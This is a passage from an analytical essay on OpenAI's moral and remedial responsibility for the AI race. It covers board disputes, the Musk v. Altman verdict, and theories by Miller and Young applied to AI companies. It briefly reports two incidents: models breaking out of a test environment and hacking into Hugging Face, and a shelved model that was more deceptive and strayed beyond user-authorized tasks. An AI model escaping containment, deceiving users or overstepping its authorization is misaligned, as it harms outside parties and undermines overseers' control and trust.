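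According to Heath, Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because his company sold access to competitors' models. Toner testified that the conflict did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become more active in overseeing them.

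Both disputes came after the launch, so fear of losing a seat cannot explain why the outside directors asked so little in 2022. But the disputes suggest that a firmer board might not have had an easy time. A director who demanded more information risked her seat, though not her livelihood, and she held that seat to protect the public from the company.

### What the trial decided

Much of this testimony comes from Musk v. Altman, which settled none of these questions. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a business, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman removed from the board. His lawyers brought up the board's ignorance of the launch to attack Altman's honesty.

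On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU reported. Musk said he would appeal. Because the jury found the suit late, it did not have to decide whether a trust had existed or whether Altman had misled the directors. It was never asked whether OpenAI had started a race. The verdict therefore does not clear Altman of what Toner described, or mean that a court accepted the testimony against him.

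### What is left for the company

Pettit's main example of a company that was itself to blame is the operator of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to another post, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers on shore had turned down requests for a warning light on the bridge. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. The company was prosecuted for manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because English law then allowed a conviction only if a senior individual was personally guilty of manslaughter, and the evidence did not support a case against one.

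OpenAI had a similar gap. Nobody had the job of asking how a popular chatbot would affect competitors, although OpenAI recruited forecasters to study that question for GPT-4. Altman was thinking about Anthropic, the engineers about getting the chatbot ready in two weeks, and much of the company about GPT-4. The outside directors did not know the launch was coming.

Individuals are still responsible for part of this failure. Thompson returned to the problem of many hands in 2014 and argued that people should answer for how they design an organization as well as for what they do in it. Altman and Brockman could have required the same questions before every public release, and the directors could have insisted that they do so. Failing to do this adds to each person's own share of the blame.

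People at OpenAI habitually judged the danger of a release by how powerful the model was, so an older model in a new form looked safe to almost everyone. No one person chose this habit, and each of them could reasonably rely on colleagues who were making the same assumption. But the company had the knowledge and staff to correct it, and it gained users and investors from the launch. It is fair to blame OpenAI itself for the habit, and the blame stays with the company even though Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley have all left.

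## Does OpenAI owe anything now for its part in the race?

Nobody can undo the launch of ChatGPT, but the race continues and somebody has to deal with it. On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that the leading companies have a "moral responsibility" to address "the challenges they have set in motion". The legislators were claiming that the companies have a remedial responsibility, a duty to help put things right whether or not they are to blame. They did not single out OpenAI or discuss 2022.

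### Reasons to pick someone out

The political philosopher David Miller (2008) points out in *Global Justice and Climate Change* that if a duty falls on humanity in general, everyone can leave it to someone else. In his theory of remedial responsibility, he therefore looks for reasons to assign the duty to particular people or groups. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, lists these reasons: having caused the problem, being at fault for it, having benefited from it, being able to help without an unreasonable burden, and having ties to the people who suffer.

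Suppose a chemical has leaked into a village's well. A factory caused the leak when its tank burst, perhaps through bad luck. An inspector is at fault for taking a bribe to pass the tank. A shopkeeper has made a fortune selling bottled water, a nearby army camp has the only pump, and people in the next village have relatives in this one. Each has some reason to help.

Miller says "there is no algorithm" for weighing these reasons and that people have to rely on their intuitions (quoted in Brooks, *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*). In an earlier article, *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objected that Miller's theory might let those at fault for causing a problem escape any duty to fix it. A sensible answer is that the army should pump out the well today and bill the inspector and the factory.

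Iris Marion Young, another political philosopher, started with the example of clothes made in sweatshops. Shoppers do not beat or underpay the workers, but their purchases help keep the system going. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such a system shares a duty to change it, that they can fulfil this duty only by acting together, and that people with more power over the system should do more. She still blames managers who mistreat their workers, but she thinks blame often makes people defensive and makes them look for someone else to accuse. AI companies do this when they blame each other.

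The factory owners in Young's example say that competitors would undercut them if they treated workers better. AI companies make a similar argument about slowing down. Young was writing about people whom a system already dominates or deprives, whereas the worst harms of the AI race are still risks. But her argument seems to apply here too, because the companies expose people to these risks without giving them a say.

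Gunnemyr objects that taking part in a harmful system is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. A garment worker who would lose her livelihood by protesting may owe nothing even though she takes part, while an outsider who could easily help may owe a good deal. Similarly, a student who uses ChatGPT is part of the market that drives the race but owes next to nothing, while a government that has never built a model may owe a lot. Miller's list fits these cases better, though Young is right that no single company can end the race.

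### Four companies in four orders

The table ranks the companies on four of Miller's grounds, where 1 means the strongest reason to help. The rankings are rough judgements based on the record up to 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Caused the race** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Was at fault in 2022 and 2023** | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |
| **Benefited** | 1 | 4 | 2= | 2= |
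| **Can afford to slow down** | 3= | 1 | 2 | 3= |

OpenAI did the most to cause the race because it launched ChatGPT, and Microsoft did the second most because it paid for much of OpenAI's work and put a chatbot in Bing. It is hard to say whether OpenAI or Google is more at fault. OpenAI neglected a danger that its own researchers had described, and Google released Bard over its reviewers' objections.

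OpenAI has also benefited the most. It had about 300 staff at the launch, and in July 2026 nearly 10,500 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, but it later sold Claude in a market that ChatGPT had opened, so it has some duty to help even if it did nothing wrong that year. Google gained least, since ChatGPT threatened its main business. But Google and Microsoft have large profits from other products, so they could survive a slower year in AI much more easily than OpenAI and Anthropic could.

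The first row would look different if it ranked the companies by how much they keep the race going today. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described a race between OpenAI and Anthropic and said "neither company is acting responsibly".

Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, doubts that anyone can work out how much each party contributed to a complex economic problem or gained from it. It is much easier to see what each can do. But Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, thinks capacity alone is too simple a basis for choosing which companies should act. In the well example, the army should start work because it has the pump, but that gives the inspector no reason to keep his bribe. OpenAI's history likewise gives it a duty to go first and to accept more of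 the burden, but its rivals have duties too and cannot wait for OpenAI to finish.

### If only one company slows down

The usual objection is that if a company slows down, another will take its place. Defenders of the launch make the same argument when they say that each firm must keep up. The objection is partly true. Suppose four companies are working towards the same dangerous ability. The leader is two months ahead of the second, three months ahead of the third and nine months ahead of the fourth.

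| Who pauses for six months | How much later the ability arrives |
|---|---|
| **The leader** | 2 months |
| **The first two companies** | 3 months |
| **The first three companies** | 6 months |

In this example, a leader that pauses alone delays frontier AI by two months and ends up four months behind its nearest rival. The third company to join the pause adds more delay than the second, because the next competitor is so far behind. The example assumes that rivals continue at the same speed, but they might speed up to take the lead or slow down because nobody is pressing them.

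Acting alone therefore achieves something, but it requires a large sacrifice. Some steps require much less and do not depend on what rivals do. A company can share its safety research, refuse to release a model that fails its tests, and stop lobbying against rules it says it wants.

OpenAI could also promise to slow down if its rivals do. Miller argues that countries can keep a fair climate agreement without a world government to enforce it, as long as each can see that the others are complying. He also asks whether those who keep an agreement must do more when others break it, or may do less. Doing less is easier to defend for AI companies than for countries cutting emissions. A country that burns less coal helps the climate whatever its neighbours do, but most of the benefit of a company's pause may be lost if its closest rival carries on.

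Bores and colleagues want the companies to negotiate a conditional arrangement of this sort together and third parties to check it. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an earlier scheme, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities and other developers pause related work. It also cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. Talks may have begun. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in *DeepMind CEO* that he was discussing safety measures with other leading laboratories, but he gave no details. Competition law limits what the laboratories can agree to.

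Binding rules would avoid that legal problem and reach companies that refuse to cooperate. Young gives the standard argument for them, that a legal minimum lets decent employers treat workers well without fear of being undersold by less scrupulous ones. The main obstacle is political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If the fourth company in the example is a Chinese laboratory, he is right that a six-month pause would shrink the American lead, but the Americans would still be three months ahead.

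### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

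*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports 350 signatures from OpenAI, about 3.3% of its staff, compared with 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Microsoft employees also signed, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The signers included Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who had once opposed selling AI, and John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT and now works elsewhere.

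For the employees, signing was close to what Young recommends. None of them could slow the race alone, so they joined with people at rival companies to ask for a way to slow it together. It was a small first step towards repair. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought they were "softpedaling" because they did not say plainly that AI might destroy civilization, though saying so might have lost them many signatures.

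OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said the company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The endorsement required very little of OpenAI, because the statement left it free to continue at full speed. A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to take both sides in the dispute over how to handle the technology.

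OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Altman said that OpenAI paused its own testing while it made the environment more secure, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. The pause was an ordinary precaution, like closing a laboratory after a leak, but it also showed that OpenAI could halt work, at least briefly, without waiting for its rivals.

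### Altman backs a slowdown

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further than the employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Altman joined the call (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*), and so did Elon Musk (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

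Altman's support could help even before OpenAI slows down. In the milder of the two games in the first section, a company should wait if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait, so Anthropic and Google have less reason to hurry if they believe Altman.

They also have reason to doubt Altman's support for a slowdown. Patell and Guest, writing about promises between states, note that a public commitment reassures others only if whoever made it would lose more than they gained by breaking it. A company that broke ranks during a slowdown might gain the lead in a very valuable technology, and would mainly suffer embarrassment. OpenAI has already left its earlier promise of restraint, the stop-and-assist clause, out of its 2026 principles, and it released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, shortly before Altman backed the slowdown. His support is best seen as an offer to make amends that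 OpenAI has not yet carried out.

### A shelved model and four assessors

Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized.

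OpenAI gave up a release in a close race, which is more than it did in November 2022. But the decision was mainly prudence, with some self-interest, since any responsible company would hold back a product that deceives its customers, and selling one would have been bad for business. It may also have eased the pressure on competitors a little, although OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

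That month OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the assessors would publish their findings independently, though it could remove confidential information and ask for delays. Of everything OpenAI did in 2026, these agreements come closest to making amends for its part in the race, because companies cannot slow down together unless outsiders can check that each is keeping its word. Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement with METR a month earlier, so OpenAI was partly matching a rival, but it is good for companies to compete in this way.

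The agreements would count for more if OpenAI also supported making such checks compulsory. Alex Bores, one of the five legislators, has accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores is not neutral, since he sponsored a similar law, and OpenAI can fairly say it would prefer one national standard to 50 state ones. But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement when competition intensifies, which is when outsiders most need to see what it is doing.

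### Rules that suit the leaders

OpenAI has asked for rules as well. In June it called for an international body that could slow AI, a week after Anthropic made a similar statement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Altman wants a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to advanced models and markets to make them comply. Hassabis and Amodei have published their own plans, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's.

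Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. A $5 million safety test would take 0.05% of yearly revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% at one that earns $50 million. A slowdown can also protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Coming from OpenAI, the proposal can look like an attempt to block competitors after moving too fast itself.

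It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI supports rules to protect its position, but a rule can help OpenAI and still make everyone safer. All three chief executives say they want to regulate only the small class of models that could do catastrophic harm. The main issue is who would pay. For climate change, Miller favours "equal sacrifice", under which every country that can afford it gives up the same amount of economic growth per person. Under a similar principle for AI, the largest companies would pay to test smaller companies' models, and the leaders could not use a slowdown to lock in their customers. If OpenAI supported rules on those terms, it would be much harder to accuse it of protecting its position.

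OpenAI could also publish its forecasters' estimate of how much delaying GPT-4 by six months would have slowed the race, something no rival can do for it. Governments and competitors who are now deciding whether the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its drawbacks could use the figure, and OpenAI would not fall behind its rivals by releasing it.
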